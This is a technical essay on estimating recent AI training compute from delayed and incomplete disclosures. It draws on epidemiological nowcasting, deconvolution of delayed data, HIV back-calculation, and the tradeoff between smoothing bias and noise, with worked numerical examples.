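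Britain's statistics office has a problem even closer to ours, because new firms reach its business register some time after they start. *Estimating the Undercoverage of a Sampling Frame Due to Reporting Delays* uses register entries from 1995 to 1998 to predict how many existing firms were not yet on the register.

### A small reporting triangle

Suppose an analyst counts released models whose training compute exceeds some threshold. For each one, the analyst notes the quarter of release and how many quarters later a compute figure appeared. With invented numbers, the record at the end of the fifth quarter might look like this:

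| Release quarter | Figure in same quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | On record now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | – | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | – | – | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | – | – | – | 8 |

Statisticians call this a reporting triangle, after the shape of the empty corner, where the figures have not had time to appear. F(d) is the chance that a figure appears within d quarters of a model's release. It is unrelated to F(t), the earlier symbol for frontier training compute. The same calculation works for monthly data, with d counting months.

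Of the 44 figures on record, 24 (55 per cent) appeared in the quarter of release, but this share overestimates F(0). The eight figures for models from quarter 5 could only have been immediate, since any slower ones are still to come. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) explain in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* that a case enters the data only when its second event happens, so long delays are missing among recent cases. Here the second event is the appearance of the compute figure, because nobody knows that a model is above the threshold until then.

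The statistician Jerald Lawless published a correction in 1994, which Höhle and an der Heiden restate. It starts with the longest delay and uses only quarters old enough to show it. Models from quarters 1 and 2 have 20 figures, of which two took three quarters to appear. Let g(3) be this share, 2/20 or 0.10. For a delay of two quarters, the first three rows give g(2) = 6/27, or 0.22. For one quarter, the first four rows give g(1) = 12/28, or 0.43. If every figure appears within three quarters, then

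F(2) = 1 − g(3) = 0.90

F(1) = F(2) × (1 − g(2)) = 0.70

F(0) = F(1) × (1 − g(1)) = 0.40

The corrected count is the number on record divided by the chance of being on record by now:

N = n / F(d)

The corrected count for quarter 5 is 8/0.40, or 20 models. The raw counts for quarters 1 to 5 (9, 11, 9, 7 and 8) appear to decline slightly, while the corrected counts are 9, 11, 10, 10 and 20.

The last number is much less certain than the others. If each model has a 40 per cent chance of being on record, luck alone gives the corrected count a standard error of

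√(n × (1 − F)) / F = √(8 × 0.6) / 0.4 ≈ 5.5

A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 9 to 31. This assumes F(0) is exactly 0.40, but that value is estimated from a few dozen figures. Including the uncertainty in F(0) raises the standard error to about 7, so the apparent doubling in quarter 5 could well be chance.

### A Bayesian version and its test results

Lawless's formula fails when a quarter has no figures, because zero divided by any F is zero. This happens in AI data. Costa's sample, for example, had no compute figure for any closed model released in 2026.

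McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, avoid this by linking each week to the one before. Their model gives the expected number of cases from week t that appear after a delay of d weeks as

λ(t,d) = exp(α_t) × β_d

Here exp(α_t) is the expected total for week t, and β_d is the share of cases that appear after d weeks. Each α_t equals the previous one plus a random step, so the estimate for a week with no reports comes from the weeks around it. The method is Bayesian, so it combines prior assumptions with the data and gives a probability for each possible total.

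McGough and colleagues tested this nowcasting method on 989 weeks of dengue fever data from Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of flu-like illness data from the United States, where they could compare each nowcast with the final count.

| Disease | Reported in the first week | Typical relative error | Truth inside the 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 4 per cent | 60 per cent | 87 per cent of weeks |
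| Flu-like illness | 82 per cent | 7 per cent | 100 per cent of weeks |

They also ran an older method by Höhle and an der Heiden. On dengue it produced a nowcast in only 55 per cent of weeks, because it needs at least one early report. On flu its central estimates were slightly better, but its intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true value.

Dengue reporting is the closer parallel to AI disclosure, since early reports are scarce and delays are irregular. The method did worst in the large dengue seasons of 1994, 2007 and 2010. In one week of August 2010, first-week reports rose by 17 after months of small changes. The method treated this as a surge in cases and substantially overestimated the total, though the estimate was corrected a week later. A developer that published compute figures for several AI models at once could cause the same error.

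Users of these methods must also choose how much history to learn from. For dengue, a five-week window gave a typical error of more than 700 per cent, while windows of 12 weeks or longer gave 60 to 66 per cent. For COVID-19 in New York City, where half of all reports arrived within two days, *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* found a two-week window better than a three-week one. A health department can discard old data because it gets thousands of new cases. Only a handful of large AI models appear each quarter, so a window short enough to reflect current disclosure habits contains almost no figures.

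### Why the largest model needs a different correction

We can infer from a corrected count of 20 that about 12 models are missing, but not how large they are. Frontier training compute depends on the largest models, and dividing the largest recorded figure by 0.4 would make no sense.

If disclosure does not depend on size, the largest model is as likely to be missing as any other, with probability 1 − F, or 60 per cent in the example. There is a 36 per cent chance that the two largest are both missing, and on average about 1.5 missing models are larger than the largest one on record.

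How much unreported models affect the recorded maximum depends on how many models are close to the largest. Kumar and Manning (2025) found in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that, from 2017 to 2023, each tenfold band of model size received roughly ten times as much training compute in total as the band below it, which implies that each band contained about the same number of models. If m models lie within a factor of ten of the largest, they are on average 1/m of an order of magnitude apart, and the recorded maximum is too low by about 1.5/m orders of magnitude.

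Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028. With 15, the shortfall is a factor of about 1.3. With Epoch AI's historical median of three, it would be a factor of about three. Both results assume that large models are as likely as small ones to have a reported compute figure. The shortfall would be greater if the largest models were less likely to have one.

A late figure also changes the past. When a record-breaking model gets its figure a year after release, the frontier series rises for every month since the release. Until then the series is flat, and a flat stretch looks the same whether developers have stopped scaling up or stopped disclosing. In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth by a factor of 4.6 a year would have multiplied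 the frontier by almost six in those 14 months. (The summary may itself have been out of date, since it also named Amazon's Indiana campus as the largest data centre.)

### Figures that never appear

The calculation above assumed that every figure appears within three quarters. Epidemiologists can usually assume a maximum delay too, because nearly all cases are eventually reported to the authorities. McGough and colleagues set the maximum for dengue at ten weeks after finding that over 99 per cent of early cases had been reported by then.

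Some AI developers never disclose enough for anyone to estimate a model's compute. Let π be the share of models that ever get a figure, and let H(d) be the share of those that have it within d quarters. Then

F(d) = π × H(d)

As d grows, F(d) levels off at π, the share of models whose compute is ever reported, instead of reaching 1. The triangle contains only models with a reported figure, so it can be used to estimate H but not π. The corrected count of 20 therefore includes only the models from quarter 5 whose compute will eventually be reported. If π is 0.6, the total number of models from that quarter is about 33 (20 / 0.6).

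We cannot determine π from recent data, even with a full list of releases. Suppose that half of last year's models have a compute figure today. Half of the missing figures might appear each year, bringing the total to 75 per cent next year and 88 per cent the year after, or none of them might ever appear. The data so far would be the same in either case. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports a similar case, though for documentation in general rather than compute. Google released its technical report for Gemini 2.5 very late, and Meta did not release one for Llama 4. While both reports were missing, an outsider would have had no statistical way to tell which one would appear.

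Older models give a rough estimate of π, because a model without a compute figure is usually public and can be counted, unlike an unreported infection. In May 2025, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023, or 63 per cent. Using that share as π would raise the corrected count from 20 to 32. But most notable models are much smaller than frontier models, and in Costa's sample the share for closed systems was only 30 per cent, which would raise the count to 67. The choice of π therefore changes the count by far more than the standard error of 5.5.

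### When disclosure depends on size, developer or date

Dependence on size is the hardest to correct for, because correcting for it requires the compute figures that are missing. Suppose that six of the eight models on record used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and two used more. If F is 0.4 for both groups, the corrected counts are 15 and 5. If F is 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.1 for the larger ones, the corrected counts are 12 and 20. The eight recorded figures fit both cases equally well, even though the second case has four times as many models above 10^26 FLOP.

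Large models enter Epoch AI's database sooner than small ones, but many arrive without a compute figure. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the group aims to add the most prominent releases within days, while others can take months. A very large model qualifies at once because of its cost, whereas a small one may become notable only after years of citations. An analyst who measured only the delay until entry would therefore overestimate how well the database covers frontier compute.

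Differences between developers are easier to handle because the developer's name is known, so the analyst can build a separate triangle for each group. Suppose six of the eight models are open-weight with an F of 0.9, and two are closed with an F of 0.1. The corrected total is 6/0.9 + 2/0.1, or about 27. Splitting the data removes the bias from mixing the groups, but the estimate of 20 closed models has a standard error of 13, even if their F is known exactly.

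Disclosure delays also change over time. On 23 May 2011, German officials asked health authorities to pass on suspected cases directly, which sped up reporting in the middle of the outbreak. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* warns that ignoring such changes can severely bias a nowcast. If F(0) has dropped from 0.4 to 0.2 and the analyst still uses 0.4, the corrected count is half what it should be.

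Disclosure of AI training compute has probably been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and the companies scored. In one of the paper's examples, which these changes don't affect, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but no figure in 2025.

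*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) covers 754 notable models released over a longer period, from 2010 to early 2025. It sorts them by what developers disclosed about environmental impact, and counts compute data or downloadable weights as indirect disclosure. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had neither direct nor indirect disclosure. Such models accounted for 84 per cent of language model use, measured in tokens. An F estimated from older models is therefore likely to be too high for the newest ones, which would make the corrected count too low.

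### Measuring the delay from old copies of the database

Epoch AI's model database has the release dates needed for a reporting triangle, but not the dates when compute figures appeared. In late November 2026, the field list in Epoch AI's *Records* showed a compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models, but no field for when each figure was first entered. An older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, mentions a "Last modified" date, but even a spelling correction would reset it.

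Analysts can use saved copies of Epoch's database, known as vintages, to measure how long after a model's release its compute figure appears. For each model, the analyst finds the first vintage with a compute figure and subtracts the model's release date from the vintage's date. With monthly copies, the delay is correct to within a month. Epoch offers the database as a free download, so anyone can save a copy each month, and web archives may hold older ones.

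Models that still have no figure should stay in the calculation. The share of all releases with a figure after 6, 12 and 24 months then gives F(d) directly, including any levelling off, at least for delays that the vintages cover. Deciding which models belong in the group is hard before their compute is known. Epoch flags 521 models as possibly above 10^23 FLOP, and a model can be flagged without an exact figure. That threshold is thousands of times below the frontier, so a study of the largest models would need a different way to choose the group, perhaps by including every flagship model from the leading developers.

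The analyst also needs to separate new information about models from changes in the database's rules. When Kumar and Manning used the database in 2025, a model counted as highly cited if it had over 1,000 citations; the threshold is now 5,000. Epoch's documentation has defined a frontier model both as one of the top ten by compute at release and as one of the top five. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence grades as 90 per cent intervals. A model can therefore enter or leave a group between two copies of the database even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Applying the same rules to every copy would avoid most of this.

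Nobody seems to have published an estimate of F(d) made this way. The nearest thing is a footnote in Epoch AI's 2025 projections. According to the footnote, the apparent decline in yearly model counts after 2021 began even earlier in a copy of the database from a year before. Late reporting would produce this pattern, with the decline starting later in the newer copy. The footnote doesn't give enough detail to calculate how much of the decline late reporting explains.

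Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the database runs "a handful of months" behind releases. This is sensible for a forecast to 2028, since losing one year of data has little effect on a long trend. But it does not help in estimating the latest value, because it discards the most recent evidence.

### Timely indicators in place of late totals

Economists use the word "nowcasting" for a different method, which estimates a figure from related data that arrive sooner rather than by correcting a partial count. The first official estimate of a country's gross domestic product (GDP) usually appears a month or more after the quarter ends. To estimate GDP earlier, economists use past quarters to fit an equation that links it to indicators such as retail sales, industrial output and business surveys, then put in the latest values.

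For AI, an equation of this kind might be

log C = a + b × log K + error

where C is the compute of a developer's largest run and K is the size of its chip fleet some months before release. Unlike a reporting triangle, this can give an estimate when no compute figure has appeared at all, and it estimates the size of the largest run rather than a number of models. The two approaches can also work together. McGough and colleagues note that users could add timely data such as internet searches or weather to their model, and chip sales could play the same part here.

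But fitting the equation requires past cases in which both the indicator and the true value are known. Economists have decades of quarterly GDP figures, and they use each new one to check their last nowcast and refit the equation. For AI, such cases come mostly from older or open-weight models, whose developers may have used a very different share of their chips for the final run than developers of the newest closed models. The compute used to train those closed models may never be disclosed, so there may be no figure with which to correct the equation.

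## Why does working backwards from delayed data magnify errors?

A reporting triangle works because the analyst already knows which quarter a model came out in when its compute figure appears. The date when training ended is usually not public, so an analyst who wants to know how many large runs finished in each quarter can only count releases and work backwards. This kind of calculation can turn a 1 per cent error in the data into an error of more than 100 per cent in the answer.

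### Forwards and backwards

Let x_t be the amount of some activity in quarter t, such as the number of chips that suppliers deliver, and let w_k be the share of it that shows up in the records k quarters later. The records for quarter t then contain

y_t = w_0 × x_t + w_1 × x_(t−1) + w_2 × x_(t−2) + …

Each observation y is a weighted sum of the current and earlier values of x, where the weights are the delay distribution. This operation is a convolution, and working backwards from y to x is deconvolution.

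Take an invented example in which 10 per cent of chips start work in the quarter of delivery, 30 per cent one quarter later, 40 per cent after two quarters and 20 per cent after three. Installations are then

y_t = 0.1 × x_t + 0.3 × x_(t−1) + 0.4 × x_(t−2) + 0.2 × x_(t−3)

Calculating forwards, from deliveries to installations, tends to shrink errors. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, whether or not they are running yet, so converting its sales figures into working capacity takes a calculation like this one. If the estimate for one quarter's deliveries is 10,000 chips too high, the error spreads over four quarters, and no quarter's installation estimate is more than 4,000 too high. Independent errors in different quarters also partly cancel. If they all have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the errors in installations is √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.55, times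 as large. An error that all quarters share, such as a wrong chip price, doesn't shrink.

An analyst working backwards knows the number of installations, perhaps from satellite images, and wants to estimate deliveries. The same formula relates the number of training runs that finish in a quarter to the number of models that developers release.

The formula adds quantities together, so it suits flows like these but not frontier training compute, which is a running maximum. Two models trained with 10^26 FLOP each don't make a frontier of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a record-breaking model enters the data all at once, not 10 per cent in one quarter and 30 per cent in the next. Deconvolving the frontier series would therefore give meaningless numbers. Working backwards can help with the frontier only indirectly, for example by estimating how many chips a developer had when a training run began.

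### One small error, eight quarters later

To solve the example for x, rearrange the formula so that each quarter's deliveries follow from the latest installations and the three previous answers:

x_t = 10 × y_t − 3 × x_(t−1) − 4 × x_(t−2) − 2 × x_(t−3)

Suppose suppliers deliver 100,000 chips every quarter, so 100,000 are also installed every quarter. The analyst knows the deliveries for the three quarters before the records start, but mistakenly records 101,000 installations in the first quarter and the correct 100,000 in every later one.

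| Quarter | Error in y | Error in x | Estimate of x (truth: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 0 | −30 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 6 | 0 | 70 | 170 |
| 7 | 0 | −150 | −50 |
| 8 | 0 | 150 | 250 |

By the seventh quarter, the estimate is minus 50,000 chips. Checking the estimates against the data does not reveal the error, because putting all eight back into the forward formula reproduces the data exactly (101, 100, 100 and so on).

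The errors grow because each wrong answer goes into the next three calculations. After the first quarter, the error e follows the rule

e_t = −3 × e_(t−1) − 4 × e_(t−2) − 2 × e_(t−3)

To see how such a sequence behaves, try e_t = r^t. This works if r³ + 3r² + 4r + 2 = 0, or (r + 1)(r² + 2r + 2) = 0, which has the roots −1, −1 + i and −1 − i, where i is the square root of −1. The root −1 stands for an error that changes sign every quarter and never fades. The other two have size √2, so their part of the error swings up and down while growing by a factor of 1.41 a quarter, or four a year. Counting the first quarter as t = 0, the full formula is

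e_t = 10 × (−1)^t − 20 × (√2)^t × sin(3πt/4)

The error briefly drops to 10 in the fifth quarter because the sine is zero then. An analyst watching the estimates might think they had stabilized.

Only some delays magnify errors. The sizes of the roots multiply to the last weight divided by the first, which is 0.2/0.1 = 2 here, so at least one root must have a size greater than 1 whenever the last weight exceeds the first. If 60 per cent of chips started work at once, 30 per cent a quarter later and 10 per cent after two quarters, an error of 1 would become 1.7, then −0.8, then 0.1, and soon disappear. The gap between the end of training and release is probably more like the slow example, since developers need time to test a finished model.

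### Ill-posed problems and small singular values

In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions for a well-posed problem. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) restates them: a solution must exist for any data, be unique, and change continuously with the data, so that slightly different data can't give a wildly different answer. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

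The chip example can fail all three. If deliveries can't be negative, no history fits the record of 101, 100, 100 and so on exactly, so no solution exists. If the analyst doesn't know the deliveries from before the records start, there are many solutions. Deliveries that alternate between 120 and 80 produce installations of

0.1 × 120 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 100

in one quarter and 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 120 = 100 in the next. Perfect records of installations could not distinguish this history from steady deliveries of 100.

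The third condition, stability, is a matter of degree here. With eight quarters and known starting values, the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to the error in the data, so the problem is strictly speaking stable. But the factor by which data errors are magnified grows without limit as the series gets longer, and in practice people call such problems ill-posed too.

Each singular value is the size of a change in y divided by the size of the change in x that caused it, for one of a set of basic patterns of change. The ratio is high for a steady rise in x, which changes y by almost as much. It is near zero for a rapid alternation of rises and falls, because each observation averages over them. Working backwards from y to x means dividing by the singular values, so when one is small, a small error in y becomes a large error in x.

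For eight quarters of the chip example, the smallest singular value is about 0.0032, so the most damaging pattern of errors in y is magnified about 310 times. This pattern corresponds to changes in deliveries of roughly +2, −9, +18, −23, +13, +16, −55 and +75, which together would change installations by at most 0.3 in any quarter. The two largest changes are in the last two quarters, which a nowcast is meant to estimate.

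More accurate measurement helps less than one might hope. *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (Embree, 2025) demonstrates this with blurred images, which follow the same kind of equation as delayed data. Embree blurred a row of 100 pixels, added random noise of 0.1 per cent and applied the exact inverse of the blur. Most of the recovered values were far from correct. At 1 per cent noise, the blurred version gave a better impression of the original image than the recovered one. He then blurred a barcode made of zeros and ones without adding noise. The computer's rounding errors alone made some recovered values more than 100 times too large.

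Even turning a total into a rate means working backwards. The lecture notes show that differentiation magnifies a ripple in the data in proportion to its frequency, with no upper limit. Suppose an analyst estimates the world's stock of AI chips at 24 million H100-equivalents in one quarter and 31 million in the next, each with an independent standard error of 2 million. The standard error is only 6 to 8 per cent of the stock, but for the 7 million added during the quarter it is 2.8 million, or 40 per cent. *On deconvolution methods* gives a method for differentiating noisy data whose guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the error in the data, even if the analyst knows a limit on how sharply the true series can bend, so data a hundred times as accurate would make the guarantee only ten times as tight.

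### Why the newest value is the least certain

The latest quarter's deliveries, the newest value of x, have entered the installation data only once so far, with a weight of 0.1. If deliveries doubled from 100 to 200 that quarter, installations would rise only from 100 to 110. Satellite-based estimates of a site's power are often off by more than 10%, so the analyst could easily miss the doubling or see one that never happened.

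The errors in all the earlier estimates also carry over into the newest one. If every observation of y has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of x has a standard deviation of 10 in the first quarter, 77 in the fourth and 237 in the eighth.

Later data can improve an earlier estimate only if the analyst assumes something about how neighbouring quarters are related, such as that deliveries change smoothly. Next quarter's installations will include another 30 per cent of the newest deliveries, but also 10 per cent of next quarter's own deliveries, which are unknown too, so each new quarter adds one equation and one unknown. The analyst can also solve the equations by starting with the newest quarters and moving into the past. An error of 1 in y then never causes an error above 12.5 in x, but the calculation has to start from the three newest values of x, which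 are the ones the analyst wants to find.

Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani ran into these problems with real data in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021). They wanted to know how many Americans had developed symptoms each day, but the public counts gave only the day health departments reported each case, typically five to ten days later. When they deconvolved the counts available on a given day, the estimates for the latest days were highly volatile because most of the relevant reports had not come in yet.

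Right truncation also made the delays look shorter than they were, as it does in a reporting triangle. Jahja and colleagues therefore corrected the delay distribution, applied extra smoothing near the end of the series, and added faster signals such as medical claims, surveys and Google searches about loss of smell.

### Back-calculating HIV infections

In the 1980s, epidemiologists faced a much longer delay. Doctors reported cases of AIDS, but people had caught HIV, the virus that causes it, about ten years earlier on average, and few knew when. The statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail developed back-calculation to estimate past infections from AIDS cases. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* gives the expected number of diagnoses in a period as a sum over all earlier infections, each weighted by the probability that it develops into AIDS in that period. This sum is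 a convolution of past infections with the delay distribution, which here is the distribution of incubation periods. The analyst then looks for the infection history that makes the observed diagnoses most likely.

The method gave a usable estimate of the total. Karon and Dondero's *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* reports on a 1989 workshop of 70 specialists where several analysts compared results. The analysts' estimates of the number of Americans then living with HIV ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million, and all but one were at least 850,000. Blood surveys, which don't depend on the incubation period, suggested a plausible range of 800,000 to 1.2 million.

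Back-calculation could not show how fast HIV was spreading at the time. Few people develop AIDS within two years of infection, so AIDS case data reflected almost none of the newest infections. One analyst's results implied only about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 to 1988, but screening of military personnel showed the true number was much higher. According to CDC's appendix on methods, the agency instead used a version in which the same analyst assumed 50,000 infections for those three years. For some of its projections of AIDS cases, CDC allowed for anything from zero to 150,000 new infections a year since mid-1987.

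Computer programs still produced estimates for the latest years, often with error bars that were too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Backprojection*, a comment on the review *Backcalculation of HIV Infection Rates* (Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, 1993), Carlin and Gelman (1993) were puzzled by how little random variation seemed to contribute to the reported uncertainty. Infections could have jumped in the last year or two with hardly any effect on AIDS counts. They suggested that "when the data are uninformative, smoothing takes over", meaning that the program continues the earlier trend and its error bars leave out most of the real uncertainty.

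Forecasts built on back-calculation varied widely too. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* lists two such models, which projected between 84,000 and 295,000 cumulative American AIDS cases by the end of 1991, compared with an actual count of 230,941.

### Three ways to go back in time

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists faced shorter delays but had less time to decide. To track the effective reproductive number, the average number of people each infected person infects, they needed to know when people had caught the virus. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated epidemic, whose true course was known, to test three ways of reconstructing infection dates.

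One common approach was to draw a random delay from the delay distribution for each reported case and subtract it from the report date. This was the least accurate of the three. The original delay has already spread one day's infections over many days of reports, and subtracting random delays spreads them out again. Peaks become lower and wider, and sudden changes look gradual.

Another approach was to move the whole curve back by the average delay. This neither adds nor removes blur, and it leaves a gap at the end as long as the average delay. It worked reasonably well when delays were short and similar for everyone, but less well with deaths, which follow infection after a longer and more variable time.

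Deconvolution recovered the peaks and valleys best, but Gostic and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to errors in the mean, spread or shape of the delay distribution. If the assumed delays are badly wrong, deconvolution and shifting can both give "spurious precision" about when a change happened. Errors in the correction for unreported cases and errors in the reconstructed dates can also magnify each other.

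Estimates of AI hardware mostly rely on shifting. To work out when chip makers used components, Epoch AI moves chip sales back by 12 weeks for silicon and eight weeks for advanced packaging and memory. This avoids the rapidly growing errors of the chip example but blurs any sudden change. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, partly because the quarterly figures depend on these assumed lags.

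Annual totals are also more reliable than quarterly estimates in deconvolution, because errors with opposite signs partly cancel. The eight quarterly estimates in the chip example add up to 380 for the first year and 480 for the second. The true total is 400 in both years, so the errors are 5 and 20 per cent, compared with up to 150 per cent for a single quarter.

### When the delay itself is unknown

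So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the delay distribution exactly. In AI, nobody outside the companies knows how long developers usually hold a finished model before release, and longer records may not solve the problem this causes.

Suppose the total training compute of newly released models grows smoothly by a factor of 4.6 a year. If developers release every model three months after training ends, runs finishing now use 4.6^0.25, or about 1.5, times as much compute as the models being released now. If they wait nine months, the factor is 4.6^0.75, or about 3.1. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, yet both fit the release data. Ten more years of such data would not show which delay is right, because a fixed delay changes the level of an exponential curve but not its growth rate.

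A changing delay can also look like a change in activity. Suppose ten runs finish every quarter and developers release each model one quarter later. Then developers start holding half of their new models for an extra quarter. Releases drop to five for one quarter and then return to ten, because models held over from the previous quarter replace those being held back. An analyst who assumed a constant delay would conclude that only five runs had finished in one of the quarters. Release counts alone could never correct the mistake, because a one-quarter drop in finished runs would produce the same counts as the longer delay.

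American epidemiologists faced this kind of problem in mid-1987, when growth in AIDS cases slowed. Karon and Dondero list three explanations that the workshop considered: fewer gay men might have caught HIV in the early 1980s, new treatments might have lengthened the incubation period, or doctors might have been reporting cases less completely or more slowly. Other records helped narrow these down. Death statistics gave no sign that reporting had become less complete. Records of who had received zidovudine, the first effective HIV drug, suggested that about 4,000 gay men with weakened immune systems but no AIDS diagnosis had taken it between March and September 1987. Gail and his colleagues had calculated that treating 5,000 to 7,000 such men early that year could explain the whole slowdown, so treatment could well have accounted for a large part of it.

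Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1992), in *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation*, showed how much estimates of past infections depend on the assumed delay between infection and AIDS. They estimated the incubation period from three groups of patients and got three substantially different distributions. Each fitted the national AIDS counts as well as a model that allowed for treatment did, but they implied very different histories of infection. Estimating changes in the incubation period as part of the calculation didn't help, because the result depended heavily on the starting distribution. They concluded that back-calculation might be too unreliable to use without other evidence on infections.

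The delay can also differ between groups. *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period* (Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, 1991) found that differences in incubation period between populations were probably large enough to have a big effect on estimated infection rates. AI developers may differ just as much in how long they test a finished model before release.

Epidemiologists usually have far more data on delays than AI researchers do, but they still struggle to estimate them. Jahja and colleagues had nearly 30 million patient records, but more than half lacked the date when symptoms began. The records were too patchy to estimate delays for each place, so the researchers assumed the same delays for the whole country, although they did not believe this was true. Recent methods still start from an assumed delay. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) proposes a new form of deconvolution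 that takes the delay distribution as an input, but notes that delays may change over time. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* uses delays observed during Hong Kong's fifth and sixth waves.

HIV researchers made progress by adding observations with a different delay. The model in *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium reveals higher prevalence* separates new diagnoses by stage of illness. It assumes that people diagnosed during a recent infection caught the virus a median of three months earlier, and people diagnosed with AIDS a median of ten years earlier. Fixing these two delays lets the model estimate both the number of infections and the delay for people diagnosed between those stages. For AI, a few confirmed training end dates would help estimate the release delay more than many more years of release counts would.

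## How much should the series be smoothed?

Working backwards from noisy data gives a stable answer only if the analyst adds an assumption, usually that the true series changes smoothly. Smoothing also helps when working backwards isn't necessary, because a single compute estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and averaging several reduces the error. But smoothing makes the estimate lag, and training compute grows so fast that an average over the past year's models is already well below the present level.

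### Averaging the latest models

Suppose an analyst averages the base-10 logarithm of training compute over the leading models of the past h years. If compute grows fivefold a year, its logarithm rises by log 5, or 0.70, each year. The models in the window are h/2 years old on average, so the average lags the present by

0.70 × h/2 = 0.35h orders of magnitude

This lag is the bias, and a shorter window reduces it. But a shorter window also contains fewer models, which makes the average noisier. Suppose developers release six leading models a year, and each compute estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The window then contains 6h models, and the variance of their average is 0.5²/(6h), or 0.25/(6h). Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

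(0.35h)² + 0.25/(6h)

Setting the derivative to zero gives h³ ≈ 0.17, so the best window is about 0.55 years, or six and a half months, and contains only three or four models. The table gives each error as a factor. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Window | Too low by a factor of | Noise (one standard deviation) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
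| 6.6 months | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

Any window from five to nine months keeps the typical error below a factor of 2.3, so the exact choice within that range matters little. Halving the error on the logarithmic scale would take eight times as many models with compute figures. If only two models a year get a compute figure, the best window is almost ten months and the typical error is a factor of three.

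Six models a year is close to the historical rate, because Epoch AI's study of training times used 38 leading language models released since 2020. The assumed error is between the standard deviations implied by Epoch's two better confidence grades, about 0.3 and 0.6. Speculative estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.9, which again raises the typical error to a factor of three.

The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If an analyst estimates several models' compute from the same benchmark curve, or assumes the same utilisation for all of them, the estimates err in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove the error. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging even an unlimited number of them would leave an error of a factor of 2.3.

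Averaging also estimates the typical compute of the leading models, which is less than the largest of them used. To estimate frontier training compute, the analyst has to add the usual gap between the two, and that gap is uncertain too.

### Fitting a straight line

A straight line fitted to the logarithms has no such lag if growth is steady, because the fit estimates the growth rate and extends it to the present. But the estimated growth rate adds noise. For m models spread evenly over the window, with error variance σ², the variance of the line at the end of the window is

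σ²/m × (1 + (h/2)² / (h²/12)) = 4σ²/m

The 1 inside the brackets accounts for error in the line's average level, and the other term accounts for error in its slope. The effect of a slope error grows with distance from the middle of the window, and the end of the window is h/2 away. The variance of the release dates is h²/12. The total is four times the variance of a plain average over the same models.

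If the trend is straight, the line's typical error with two years of data, or 12 models, is a factor of 1.9. That is better than the best average, and far better than an average over the same two years. A longer window reduces the line's error further, as long as the growth rate stays constant. The next table shows what happens if growth stopped a year before the end of the data.

| Window for the line | Typical error, steady growth | Typical error, growth stopped a year ago |
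|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 years | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 years | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The seven-year line appears most precise when its error is largest. A parabola could follow a bend in the trend, but its variance at the end point is nine times that of an average, so with 12 models the typical error would be a factor of 2.7.

An analyst who trusts a growth rate from older data could also keep the plain average and add back the missing 0.35h. With a one-year window, that would reduce the typical error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 1.6. But if growth had slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold during that year, the corrected average would be about 1.4 times too high. The correction is safe only if growth hasn't changed, and the analyst is often trying to find out whether it has.

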